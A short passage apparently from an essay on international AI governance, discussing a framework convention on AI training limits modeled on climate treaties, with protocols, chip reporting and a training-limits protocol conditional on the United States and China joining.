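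A year is very little time to negotiate limits on training, but it might be enough for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols. Governments did this for climate change, and Scholefield and colleagues discuss proposals to do the same for AI. Two researchers they cite, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, recommend listing the planned protocols at the outset, with timetables for negotiating them. Every country could then join the framework and start reporting its chips, while a protocol on training limits would take effect only once the United States and China had joined it.
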